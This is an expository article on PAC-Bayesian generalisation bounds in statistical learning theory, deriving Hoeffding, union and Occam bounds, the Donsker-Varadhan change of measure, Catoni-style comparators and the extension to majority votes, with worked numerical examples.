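# PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds: McAllester, Seeger and Catoni, and how the bounds are derived

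## Generalisation bounds and the limits of counting predictors

PAC-Bayesian bounds are theorems of statistical learning theory that give an upper limit on the average error of a randomised predictor on new data. The limit depends on the predictor's average error on the training data and on how far training has moved a probability distribution over prediction rules from its starting point. David McAllester proved the first such bounds in the late 1990s, and Matthias Seeger and Olivier Catoni later found sharper ones. "PAC" is short for "probably approximately correct", a phrase from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) explains the phrase using the case Valiant studied, in which some rule makes no mistakes, so that with large probability the error of the learned rule is approximately the correct value, zero.

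Earlier, simpler generalisation bounds depend on the number of predictors a learning method can choose from. They are useful when there are only a hundred. A neural network with parameters stored at finite precision can represent so many predictors that the bound is usually too large to be informative. If the parameters are continuous, the number of predictors is infinite, and so is the bound.

### Risk, empirical risk and confidence

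Suppose that an unknown distribution D generates pairs (X, Y) of an input and its label, such as a day's barometer reading and whether it rained. A predictor h turns an input into a guess at the label. A loss function ℓ scores the guess with a number from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). In classification the usual choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of h is its expected loss on a fresh pair from D:

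R(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)].

Under the zero-one loss this is just the probability of a mistake. Nobody can compute it, because D is unknown. What one can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on n examples:

R̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(Xᵢ), Yᵢ).

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the true risk R(h), built from the empirical risk R̂(h) and other known quantities. The two risks can differ a good deal. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives the example of a rule that always predicts "no rain", which may be wrong on 38 days out of 100 even though its true risk is 0.5.

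The theory assumes that the n examples are drawn independently from D and that future data also come from D. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in the model, and all the results depend on it. Weather on well-separated days is roughly independent. In *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, Seldin (2026) gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter. Its future data do not come from D, so no bound of this kind applies to it.

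A bound can fail because the sample is random. A bound that "holds with probability 1 − δ" fails on at most a fraction δ of the samples that D might produce. The probability is over the draw of the data, since for a fixed predictor h the risk R(h) is a fixed number and only R̂(h) varies from sample to sample. With δ = 0.05, at most one sample in twenty gives a limit below the true risk, but it is impossible to tell from the sample alone whether it is one of these.

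### One fixed predictor

If a single predictor h is chosen before anyone looks at the data, its losses on the n examples are independent random numbers in [0, 1] with mean R(h). The standard way to bound how far their average can stray from R(h) uses an exponential moment, the expected value of the exponential of the deviation.

Write U for R(h) minus the loss on one example. U has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. Let φ(t) = ln E[exp(tU)]. Then φ(0) = 0, and φ′(0) = E[U] = 0. The second derivative φ″(t) is the variance of U under a reweighted distribution on the same interval, and no variable confined to an interval of length 1 has a variance above 1/4. Taylor's theorem then gives φ(t) ≤ t²/8, a result known as Hoeffding's lemma. Independence turns the expectation of a product into a product of expectations, so with t = λ/n for any λ > 0 the n factors combine into

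E[exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h)))] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

The next step is Markov's inequality: a non-negative random variable V satisfies P(V ≥ a) ≤ E[V]/a. With V = exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h))) and a = exp(λs), it yields

P(R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ s) ≤ exp(λ²/(8n) − λs).

The right side is smallest at λ = 4ns, where it equals exp(−2ns²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for s gives Hoeffding's bound: with probability at least 1 − δ,

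R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Exponentiating, applying Markov's inequality and then choosing the best λ is called the Chernoff method, and nearly every PAC-Bayesian bound uses some version of it. Here the best λ depends only on n and δ, so we can fix it before seeing the data. When the complexity term depends on the data, the best λ does too, so we can no longer fix it in advance.

Hoeffding published the inequality in 1963, in a paper now included in his collected works as Hoeffding (1994), *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*. According to Bentkus (2004), *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, nobody improved the paper's inequalities until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted certain missing factors. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) is 0.039. A fixed predictor that errs on 5 per cent of the examples therefore has a risk of at most 0.089, with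 95 per cent confidence.

### Why choosing from the data spoils the bound

Learning means picking a predictor because it did well on the data, so the proof above no longer applies. The expectation factorised only because h did not depend on the examples. If h depends on all n of them, its n losses are no longer independent draws with mean R(h), and R̂(h) tends to be too low. The one-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, is an extreme case. Each training example is its own nearest neighbour, so the empirical risk is zero whatever the true risk is.

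The guarantee for a single predictor weakens quickly when that predictor is selected from many by its empirical risk. Among 100 classifiers that guess at random, each with risk 0.5 and independent errors, the best will typically have an error of about 0.46 on 1,000 examples. Hoeffding's bound for a single predictor, with a nominal failure rate of 5 per cent, would put the best classifier's risk below 0.499, which is false. The chance that the bound fails is under 1 per cent for any one of the hundred, but a little over a half for the one with the lowest empirical risk.

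The repair is to make the bound hold for every candidate at once, so that the manner of choosing no longer matters. The union bound says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Given M predictors, apply Hoeffding's bound to each with failure probability δ/M. The M failure probabilities add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, for all M predictors simultaneously,

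R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)).

Choosing among M predictors adds a ln M term under the square root in the bound, and this term grows slowly with M. Alquier gives an example with M = 100, n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and a best empirical risk of 0.26. The margin is √(ln(2,000)/2,000) ≈ 0.062, so the bound on the risk is 0.322. If that classifier had been chosen before seeing the data, the bound would have been 0.299.

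The other case in Alquier's tutorial is a small neural network that sorts greyscale images of 100 × 100 pixels into two classes. It has 10,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, and each of its 1,000,100 weights is either −1 or +1, so there are 2^1,000,100 possible networks. Suppose one of them classifies all of n = 10,000 training images correctly. The logarithm of M/δ is about 693,219, and the limit on the risk is

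0 + √(693,219/20,000) ≈ 5.89.

A risk cannot exceed 1, so the statement is true and empty. Such a bound is called vacuous. (The tutorial prints 13.58 for this quantity, which does not follow from its own formula. It also says that a million images would still leave the bound vacuous; the formula then gives 0.589, no longer vacuous but worse than tossing a coin.)

Better algebra can't improve the counting bound much, as an example of Seldin's shows. Suppose a learner must predict from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the class contains all 2^(2n) possible tables, and the sample has n students. Some table fits the sample perfectly, but its entries for students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total, are only guesses, so its expected risk is at least 1/4. A table with 1,000,100 entries has as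 many settings as the binary network. After training on 10,000 entries, the remaining 99 per cent are guesses, and the table's expected risk is about 0.495. Any bound that uses only M, n and the training error must hold for this table as well as for the network, so it can never guarantee that the network does more than slightly better than chance. A better bound must use some further fact about the predictor that training produced.

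### Unequal weights

Nothing obliges one to divide the failure probability equally. Before seeing the data, assign each predictor h in a finite or countable class a weight P(h) ≥ 0, with the weights summing to at most 1, and let the bound for h fail with probability P(h)δ. The failures still add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all h,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

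Equal weights P(h) = 1/M recover the ln M term. Unequal weights give a tighter bound for predictors with weight above 1/M and a looser one for those below it. The weights must not depend on the sample, because Hoeffding's bound requires a failure probability fixed in advance.

Seldin applies this to binary decision trees, which reach an answer through a sequence of yes-or-no tests. A full tree of depth d has 2^d leaves, and there are 2^(2^d) ways to label them. If the trees of depth d share a total weight of 2^−(d+1) equally, the bound covers trees of every depth at once, and ln(1/P(h)) equals (2^d + d + 1) ln 2. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.075 for a tree of depth 3, 0.16 at depth 6 and 0.60 at depth 10. A deep tree can still have a better guarantee than a shallow one if it fits the data much more closely.

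This result is called the "Occam's razor bound", after the maxim that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. It supports that maxim less than its name suggests, because it holds for any weights fixed in advance, including weights that favour the most convoluted trees. Complicated predictors cannot all have large weights, but only because there are so many of them. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, finds a real but limited argument for simplicity in the theory. A simpler class of predictors comes with better learning guarantees, but those guarantees are relative to the class, so prior knowledge about which class contains good predictors limits how far one should favour simplicity.

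### Continuous classes

Most predictors in use, such as linear classifiers with a weight for each input feature, have real-valued parameters and so belong to uncountable classes. If P has a density, as a Gaussian does, it gives every individual predictor probability zero, so ln(1/P(h)) is infinite and the weighted bound is vacuous. P could instead put positive probability on a countable grid of parameter values, but then the bound would cover only predictors on the grid.

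The classical solution, due to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is to count the patterns of labels that predictors produce on a sample instead of the predictors themselves. Even an uncountable class can produce only finitely many patterns on a finite sample. If their number grows polynomially with the sample size, a union bound over patterns works. The growth depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers with d features have VC dimension d + 1. In the version Seldin proves, the margin for VC dimension v is √(8 ln(2((2n)^v + 1)/δ)/n). With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.84 for ten features and exceeds 1 for twenty. Sharper constants would help, but the margin would still depend on the whole class, regardless of how much of it training searched.

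The union bound is looser than it needs to be because it adds up failure probabilities as though no two failures could happen together. Two linear classifiers with nearly equal weights make nearly the same predictions, so when the sample error is misleadingly low for one, it is misleadingly low for the other. A neighbourhood of similar predictors can also have substantial probability under P even though each predictor in it has probability zero. A bound can therefore avoid some of this looseness by giving a guarantee for a distribution over predictors instead of for a single predictor.

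### Randomised predictors, priors and posteriors

A randomised predictor is a probability distribution Q over ordinary predictors. For each new input it draws an h from Q and returns the guess h(X). Its risk and empirical risk are averages over the draw:

R(Q) = E_{h∼Q}[R(h)] and R̂(Q) = E_{h∼Q}[R̂(h)].

These are the Gibbs risk and the empirical Gibbs risk. A bound on R(Q) applies to the average risk over Q, and a particular h drawn from Q may have a higher risk.

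A PAC-Bayesian bound involves two distributions. The prior P is fixed without looking at the data that enter the bound, and the posterior Q is any distribution chosen afterwards. In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses beliefs about the world, and Bayes' rule converts it into a posterior using a probability model of the data. Here P is used to share out the failure probability, so it need not reflect anyone's beliefs, and a poor choice makes the bound loose but not false. The bound holds for all Q simultaneously, so Q need not come from Bayes' rule. Seldin points out that the Bayesian posterior typically does not minimise the bound.

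In place of ln(1/P(h)), the cost is now the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P, the average under Q of the log density ratio:

KL(Q‖P) = E_{h∼Q}[ln(Q(h)/P(h))].

The KL divergence is never negative, is zero only when Q = P, and is infinite if Q puts probability where P puts none. It can take the place of ln M because the proof uses the change-of-measure inequality instead of the union bound.

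With two predictors and P = (1/2, 1/2), the posterior Q = (0.9, 0.1) has divergence 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37, and Q = (1, 0) has divergence ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The divergence is not symmetric, so exchanging (0.9, 0.1) and (1/2, 1/2) gives a different value, 0.51. In general, a posterior concentrated on a single h has KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)), which is the same term that appears in the weighted union bound. Spreading Q over several good predictors reduces the divergence. If ten of a hundred equally weighted predictors do equally well on the data, choosing one of them gives a divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, while spreading Q evenly over all ten gives ln 10 ≈ 2.3 and leaves the empirical risk unchanged.

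For continuous parameters the usual example is Gaussian. Let P be centred at zero with variance σ² in each of d directions, and let Q be centred at m with variance s². Then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)(s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1).

The first term grows with how far training has moved the centre, and the second with how much it has narrowed the spread. For d = 10, σ = 1, a centre at distance 2 from the origin and s = 0.1, the terms are 2 and about 18.1, which total about 20. As s shrinks to zero, the divergence grows without limit, which matches the infinite divergence already found for a single point.

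One more divergence is needed, to compare an observed error rate with a true one. For two coins with success probabilities q and p, the binary divergence is

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If a fixed predictor has risk p under the zero-one loss and q < p, the probability that its empirical risk is q or less is at most exp(−n kl(q, p)). This follows from the Chernoff method if we use the exact exponential moment of a coin flip instead of the estimate exp(t²/8). For q = 0.05 and p = 0.10, kl(q, p) ≈ 0.0167, so with n = 1,000 the probability is at most about 6 in 100 million. For q = 0.45 and p = 0.50, the gap is equally wide but kl(q, p) ≈ 0.0050, so the probability is at most about 7 in 1,000. The first bound is smaller because empirical risk fluctuates less when the true risk is near zero than when it is near one half. Hoeffding's bound does not reflect this difference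 because it in effect replaces kl(q, p) with the smaller quantity 2(p − q)², which is 0.005 in both cases.

### The running example and the test-set bound

The comparison of the bounds uses n = 1,000 examples, empirical Gibbs risk R̂(Q) = 0.05, KL(Q‖P) = 20 and δ = 0.05. The ten-parameter Gaussian above produces a divergence of 20, as does picking one predictor out of e^20, or about 485 million, equally weighted ones. If that predictor has the same empirical risk, the weighted union bound limits its risk to 0.05 + √((20 + ln 20)/2,000) ≈ 0.157.

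A test-set bound is the natural alternative to any such figure. It requires setting some examples aside, choosing the predictor without them, and then counting its errors on them. Langford describes this as a game in which a Learner must commit to a classifier before a Verifier draws the test examples. Because the classifier is fixed by then, the bound needs no correction for how many alternatives the Learner discarded. The bound rules out any risk high enough to make so few errors improbable, and exact binomial calculations make it very tight. Even Hoeffding's cruder formula gives 0.089 for 50 errors on 1,000 test examples, compared with 0.157 above.

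A drawback of holding out a test set is that its examples contribute nothing to training, whereas a PAC-Bayesian bound uses all n examples both to choose Q and to bound its expected error. Seldin also stresses that if someone compares a nearest-neighbour rule and a neural network on the same test set and keeps the better one, its test error is a biased estimate, because the same examples were used to choose it. A union bound over the two candidates corrects for this by adding ln 2 to the bound's confidence term.

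## Change of measure and the common proof

A test-set bound is easy to prove because the learner chooses a predictor before seeing the test examples. In a PAC-Bayesian bound, the learner chooses the posterior Q using the same examples that enter the bound, which makes averages under Q hard to control. Averages under the prior P are much easier to control because P does not depend on the examples. The change-of-measure inequality bounds an average under Q using an average under P and an added term, KL(Q‖P). In *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, Catoni (2007) calls the reliance of Q on the sample an "annoying dependence" and uses the inequality to quantify it.

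Most PAC-Bayesian proofs combine this inequality with the Chernoff method in the same way. They differ mainly in which function they use to compare empirical risk with risk, so one theorem stated for a general function of the two covers many of them.

### The Donsker-Varadhan formula

Let f be a bounded function that gives a number f(h) to each predictor h. The formula is

ln E_P[e^f] = sup over Q of (E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P)),

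where the supremum runs over all probability distributions on the predictors.

The proof reweights P by e^f. Define

P_f(h) = P(h) e^{f(h)} / E_P[e^f],

where the denominator makes the weights add up to one. Compared with P, this distribution favours predictors with large f. Taking logarithms gives ln(Q(h)/P_f(h)) = ln(Q(h)/P(h)) − f(h) + ln E_P[e^f], and averaging both sides under Q gives

KL(Q‖P_f) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[f] + ln E_P[e^f].

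The left side is never negative, so E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) is at most ln E_P[e^f] for every Q. The left side is zero only when Q = P_f, so the supremum equals ln E_P[e^f] and is attained only at P_f.

The argument uses only one outside fact, that a KL divergence cannot be negative. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function, such as the logarithm, is at most the function of the average: −KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln(P(h)/Q(h))] ≤ ln E_Q[P(h)/Q(h)] ≤ ln 1 = 0. Alquier traces the formula for finite classes to Solomon Kullback and the general case to Monroe Donsker and S. R. Srinivasa Varadhan.

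We can check it by hand with two predictors. Let P = (1/2, 1/2) and f = (ln 9, 0). Then E_P[e^f] = (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so ln E_P[e^f] ≈ 1.609, and P_f = (0.9, 0.1).

| Q | E_Q[f] | KL(Q‖P) | E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) | KL(Q‖P_f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.099 | 0 | 1.099 | 0.511 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.978 | 0.368 | 1.609 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2.197 | 0.693 | 1.504 | 0.105 |

The last two columns add up to 1.609 in every row, apart from rounding, as the identity requires. Putting all the weight on the better predictor raises the average of f, but the divergence rises by more.

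For bounds, the useful part of the formula is the inequality

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^f], for every Q.

The inequality uses an exponential average because an ordinary average under P can be small even when f is large on rare predictors. Suppose that f is 10 on a set of predictors with prior probability 1/1,000 and 0 elsewhere. The prior average of f is only 0.01, but any posterior Q confined to the set has E_Q[f] = 10. The set has a much larger effect on the exponential average, which gives ln E_P[e^f] ≈ 3.14. If Q is P restricted to the set, then KL(Q‖P) = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91, and the bound KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^f] is about 10.04, just above E_Q[f].

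### A theorem with the comparator left open

To state the general theorem, take a function Δ(q, p) that measures how far a risk p lies from an empirical risk q. This comparator must be convex in the pair (q, p), and it may take the value +∞. Germain, Lacasse, Laviolette and Marchand proved a version of the theorem in 2009, and Bégin, Germain, Laviolette and Roy gave it its present form in 2016. As Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, state it, for any P, Δ and δ fixed before seeing the data, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q simultaneously,

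Δ(R̂(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(I_Δ(n)/δ))/n.

The moment term I_Δ(n) is

I_Δ(n) = sup over r in [0, 1] of Σ_{k=0}^{n} C(n, k) r^k (1 − r)^{n−k} exp(nΔ(k/n, r)),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The sum is the expected value of exp(nΔ) for a single fixed predictor that errs with probability r on each of n examples. I_Δ(n) is thus the worst case, over all possible risks, of how large the gap tends to be by chance. It depends only on n and Δ, so anyone can compute it before seeing the data.

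A comparator Δ that grows quickly as p moves away from q limits p more tightly for a given right-hand side, but it also increases I_Δ(n). Adding a constant to Δ does not change the bound, since both sides increase by the same amount. The moment term I_Δ(n) is exactly 1 for Catoni's comparator and at most 2√n for the binary divergence kl, so at n = 1,000 its logarithm is 0 for Catoni's comparator and at most 4.15 for kl.

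The theorem bounds Δ(R̂(Q), R(Q)), so to bound the risk R(Q) we take the largest p for which Δ(R̂(Q), p) is at most the right side. Foong and colleagues show that considering only comparators that increase with p does not weaken the bound. If Δ does not increase with p, we can replace Δ(q, p) with the smallest value of Δ(q, p′) over p′ ≥ p. The new comparator is still convex and is never larger than the old one, so its moment term is no larger either. For a given right side, the largest permitted p is unchanged.

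The simplest useful comparator is linear: Δ(q, p) = (λ/n)(p − q), with λ > 0 fixed in advance. Hoeffding's lemma bounds its moment term by exp(λ²/(8n)), and rearranging gives

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

In the running example, λ = 400 gives a bound of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.057 ≈ 0.157. To three decimals, this matches the weighted union bound for one predictor of prior weight e^−20, but it also holds for posteriors spread over a continuum.

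### The proof, step by step

Write S for the sample of n examples and E_S for the expectation over samples.

The argument begins with Jensen's inequality. The Gibbs risks R̂(Q) and R(Q) are averages under Q of R̂(h) and R(h), and Δ is convex, so

nΔ(R̂(Q), R(Q)) ≤ E_Q[nΔ(R̂(h), R(h))].

This is why Δ must be jointly convex in its two arguments. When Δ is linear, the two sides are equal, so the step does not loosen the bound.

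Next comes the change of measure, with f(h) = nΔ(R̂(h), R(h)). It gives

E_Q[nΔ(R̂(h), R(h))] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln Z, where Z = E_P[exp(nΔ(R̂(h), R(h)))].

Z depends on the sample but not on Q. Since Z is never negative, Markov's inequality gives Z ≤ E_S[Z]/δ with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample.

It remains to bound E_S[Z], which is an expectation over samples of an average over predictors. Exchanging the two gives

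E_S[E_P[exp(nΔ(R̂(h), R(h)))]] = E_P[E_S[exp(nΔ(R̂(h), R(h)))]].

Tonelli's theorem permits the exchange for any non-negative quantity, provided that P does not depend on the sample. The inner expectation on the right is now for one fixed h, so Hoeffding's bound for a single predictor applies.

Under the zero-one loss, the number of errors that a fixed h makes on n independent examples has a binomial distribution with parameters n and R(h). The inner expectation is therefore the sum in the definition of I_Δ(n), with r = R(h). For other losses in [0, 1], Foong and colleagues use a lemma by Andreas Maurer. A convex function g on [0, 1] lies on or below the line joining its endpoints, so g(z) ≤ (1 − z)g(0) + z g(1). Taking expectations shows that replacing a loss with a coin flip of the same mean cannot decrease the expected value of g. Since exp(nΔ) is a convex function of the n losses, this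 argument applies to each loss in turn, until all n have been replaced with coin flips.

The sum still depends on the unknown R(h). Replacing R(h) with r and taking the supremum over r gives I_Δ(n), which bounds the sum for every h. Hence E_S[Z] ≤ I_Δ(n), and combining the steps proves the theorem. Bégin and co-authors introduced the supremum step. The 2009 version omits it and leaves ln E_S[Z] in the bound, which depends on the unknown distribution D unless Δ is chosen to remove that dependence.

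The proof uses the boundedness of the loss and the independence of the examples only to bound the inner expectation for a fixed h. Alquier points out that a PAC-Bayesian bound for unbounded losses or dependent data therefore needs only a replacement for that exponential inequality. The replacement only has to hold on average under P. The examples also need not come from the same distribution. Catoni assumes only that they are independent and defines the risk as the average error probability over the n distributions.

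### One event for all posteriors

The proof above has a single failure event, that Z exceeds E_S[Z]/δ, whereas a union bound adds up a failure probability for each predictor. On every sample outside that event, the inequality holds for every Q by algebra alone, so one application of Markov's inequality covers uncountably many posteriors. The learner may inspect the data, train by any method, compare a thousand posteriors and report the one with the smallest bound, and that bound still holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

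With the linear comparator, the event is also no larger than necessary. Whenever Z is too large, the reweighted distribution P_f violates the corresponding inequality, because the change of measure is exact at Q = P_f. Here f(h) = λ(R(h) − R̂(h)), so P_f gives extra weight to the predictors whose empirical risk most underestimates their true risk. A learner couldn't construct P_f on purpose, since R(h) is unknown, but a bound for all Q must cover it. Catoni makes the same point with a supremum over Q inside the expectation over samples. Apart from questions of measurability, controlling that supremum amounts to controlling every rule that turns samples into posteriors.

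Q can be chosen after seeing the data, but P, δ and Δ cannot. In the linear bound, the best λ depends on KL(Q‖P), which depends on the data. Foong and colleagues say that minimising the bound over such a parameter afterwards is done "illegally", because Z is a different random variable for each λ. A learner can choose among K values of λ by dividing δ equally between them, which adds ln K to the divergence. With ten values in the running example, this raises the limit by about (ln 10)/400 ≈ 0.006.

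### What goes wrong when the prior depends on the data

Exchanging the expectations is the step that requires P to be independent of the sample S. If P depended on S, the expectation over P could not be moved outside E_S. A hypothesis h drawn from P would also depend on S, so its losses on the sample could not be treated as independent draws with mean R(h).

A larger version of the birthday-parity problem shows how badly the conclusion can then fail. Suppose a million students have identity numbers, exactly half the students were born on an odd day, and the sample is 1,000 students drawn independently and uniformly. The learner's rule gives the sampled students their recorded parities and answers "even" for everyone else. Its empirical risk is zero, but it is wrong about every odd-day student outside the sample. There are at least 499,000 such students, so its true risk is at least 0.499.

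Now let the "prior" be a point mass on this rule, and let Q be the same point mass. Then KL(Q‖P) = 0. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 155, a value that one could have fixed in advance, the linear bound becomes

0 + 155/8,000 + ln(20)/155 ≈ 0.039.

The claim that the risk is at most 0.039 is false on every sample, not just one in twenty. The proof requires the mean of Z to be at most exp(λ²/(8n)) ≈ 20, but here Z = exp(λR(h)), where h is the memorising rule, and this exceeds 10^33 on every sample.

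With a legitimate prior, the same memorisation makes the KL term large. Let P be uniform over all 2^1,000,000 tables of parities, and let Q be P restricted to the tables that agree with the sample. If the 1,000 students are all different, these tables are a fraction 2^−1,000 of the total, so KL(Q‖P) = 1,000 ln 2 ≈ 693. With λ fixed in advance at a suitable value (2,360), the bound is 0.59. The Gibbs risk is 0.4995, because Q is split evenly on every student outside the sample. The bound therefore holds, and it correctly does not guarantee better performance than a coin toss.

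The prior P must be independent only of the n examples in the bound. It can be trained on separate examples, because the rest of the proof is unchanged once those examples have fixed P.

### Bounds on the average, on one draw and in expectation

The usual theorem limits the average risk over Q. The same exponential inequality also gives a limit for a single predictor drawn from Q, and another for the expected risk over samples. The linear comparator shows this with the least algebra. After the exchange of expectations, Hoeffding's lemma gives

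E_S[E_{h∼P}[exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h)) − λ²/(8n))]] ≤ 1.

Let a learner turn each sample into a posterior Q. Multiplying and dividing by Q(h) changes the average under P into one under Q. Predictors to which Q gives no weight drop out, which can only make the left side smaller. The result is

E_S[E_{h∼Q}[exp(A(h))]] ≤ 1, where A(h) = λ(R(h) − R̂(h)) − λ²/(8n) − ln(Q(h)/P(h)).

Van Erven (2014) takes this route in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*. Jensen's inequality moves the average under Q into the exponent, which gives E_S[exp(E_Q[A(h)])] ≤ 1. By Markov's inequality, E_Q[A(h)] ≤ ln(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The Q-average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) is KL(Q‖P), so this is again the linear bound on R(Q).

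For a single draw, apply Markov's inequality to exp(A(h)) directly and leave out Jensen's. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of h from Q,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + λ/(8n) + (ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

The log density ratio at the drawn predictor replaces its average, the KL divergence. This statement suits someone who draws one predictor and keeps it. The bound on R(Q) is of little use in that case. If R(Q) ≤ 0.157, Markov's inequality limits the risk of 95 per cent of draws only to 0.157/0.05 ≈ 3.1, which is vacuous.

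The log ratio need not vary much from draw to draw. For the ten-parameter Gaussian posterior of the running example, its standard deviation under Q is about 2.2, which changes the bound by 0.006 when λ = 400. At the centre the log ratio is 25, so a draw close to the centre adds more to the bound than an average one. The guarantee covers only one draw, because someone who draws repeatedly and keeps the predictor with the lowest empirical risk is in effect using a different posterior, with a different density. The proof does not average over Q inside Δ, so under the zero-one loss its analogue for other comparators does not need Δ to be convex.

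For the version in expectation, apply Jensen's inequality to the sample as well. From E_S[exp(E_Q[A(h)])] ≤ 1 it follows that E_S[E_Q[A(h)]] ≤ 0, or

E_S[R(Q)] ≤ E_S[R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ] + λ/(8n).

The ln(1/δ) term disappears because the bound has no failure probability. If the averages over samples of R̂(Q) and KL(Q‖P) were 0.05 and 20, then λ = 400 would bound the expected risk by 0.15 instead of 0.157. Alquier uses bounds of this type to compare a learning method with the best predictor in its class, because their proofs are shorter. He also reports that Alexandre Tsybakov suggested calling them "EAC-Bayes", for "expectedly approximately correct".

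The right side is an average over samples, but a learner has only one sample. The quantity computed from a sample exceeds R(Q) on average but may well be below it for the learner's sample. Catoni calls choosing parameters or estimators on this basis "a hazardous business". He still finds such bounds informative about how far one might reduce the constants in a high-probability bound, since practitioners often replace proven constants with smaller ones.

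### From the Gibbs risk to the majority vote

Most people with a distribution Q over classifiers would rather predict with the weighted majority vote, which gives each input the label with the most weight under Q, than with a single classifier drawn at random. The PAC-Bayesian theorem does not cover the majority vote directly, but a short argument extends the bound to it.

Suppose that the vote is wrong on an example (x, y) with two possible labels. Then predictors holding at least half of the weight under Q are wrong on it. Twice the weight of the mistaken predictors is therefore at least 1 whenever the vote errs, and at least 0 otherwise. Taking the expectation over examples gives

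R(majority vote) ≤ 2R(Q).

The same factor holds with more than two labels. If a wrong label wins the vote, the correct label has no more weight than the winner, so it has at most half of the total. The mistaken predictors therefore have at least half.

In the running example, the limit of 0.157 on the Gibbs risk becomes a limit of 0.315 on the risk of the vote. This is strange, because people use voting to reduce error. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, note that the factor of two is attainable in some situations, so no argument from R(Q) alone can remove it. For example, if 51 of 101 equally weighted classifiers are wrong on the same tenth of the inputs, and no classifier is wrong anywhere else, the Gibbs risk is 0.0505 and the vote errs with probability 0.10.

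A different arrangement of errors reverses the comparison. If, on each input, exactly 50 of the 101 classifiers are wrong, but not always the same 50, the Gibbs risk is 0.495 and the vote never errs. The comparison depends on whether the classifiers make their mistakes on the same inputs, which R(Q) does not measure.

The factor disappears when the loss is a convex function of the prediction, such as squared error, and the predictor averages the outputs instead of counting votes. By Jensen's inequality, the risk of the average prediction is then at most R(Q), so any upper bound on R(Q) also bounds that risk. For squared error, Alquier relates the gap between the two risks to the variance of the predictions under Q, averaged over inputs, so averaging reduces the risk most when the predictors disagree.

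### How much of this is a union bound

van Erven describes the main innovation of these bounds as a continuous version of the union bound. The case for this is strongest when Q is a point mass on a predictor h in a countable class. Then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)), and the linear PAC-Bayesian bound is identical to the weighted union bound for the same λ. The proof can even replace the union bound. In a countable class, Z is a sum of the terms P(h)exp(f(h)), none of them negative, so a limit on Z is a limit on every term at once.

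The two arguments give different results when the posterior is not a point mass. If the weighted union bound is proved with a fixed λ and then averaged over Q, its complexity term is E_Q[ln(1/P(h))], which equals KL(Q‖P) plus the entropy of Q, E_Q[ln(1/Q(h))]. The change of measure gives KL(Q‖P) alone, so its complexity term is smaller by the entropy, which is zero for a point mass and grows as Q spreads out. In the earlier example of ten equally good predictors among a hundred, the difference is ln 10 ≈ 2.3, because the union bound's term includes the information needed to single out each of the ten, although the learner never chose between them.

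In a continuous class, this saving makes the bound finite where it would otherwise be infinite. In a construction by Catoni, a set of classifiers replaces the individual classifier. Given a classifier ĥ selected in any way, let A be the set of all classifiers in the class that label the training inputs exactly as ĥ does, and let Q be P restricted to A. Then Q has the same empirical risk as ĥ, and KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(A)). The formula looks like a weighted union bound with a set in place of a single classifier, but the learner may pick the set after seeing the data. A union bound over sets would need a countable list of them, with weights assigned in advance.

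Van Erven shows that with a union bound over a countable class, one can choose the best λ for each h without loosening the bound, because P(h) and δ are known before any data arrive. This does not work for a spread-out posterior. Giving each h its own λ(h) bounds the posterior average of λ(h)(R(h) − R̂(h)), and one can no longer divide by λ to recover the Gibbs risk. A PAC-Bayesian bound must therefore either use a single λ fixed in advance or become looser to cover several.

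A comparator without λ still leaves an extra term in the bound. Foong and colleagues compare the PAC-Bayesian bound that uses the binary divergence kl with a weighted union bound that uses the same divergence. When the posterior is a point mass, the right side of the PAC-Bayesian bound is larger by ln(2√n)/n, which raises the upper bound on the risk from 0.111 to 0.117 in the running example. The union bound can also use exact binomial probabilities instead of the Chernoff estimate, and they show that no comparator in the general theorem can achieve this refinement.

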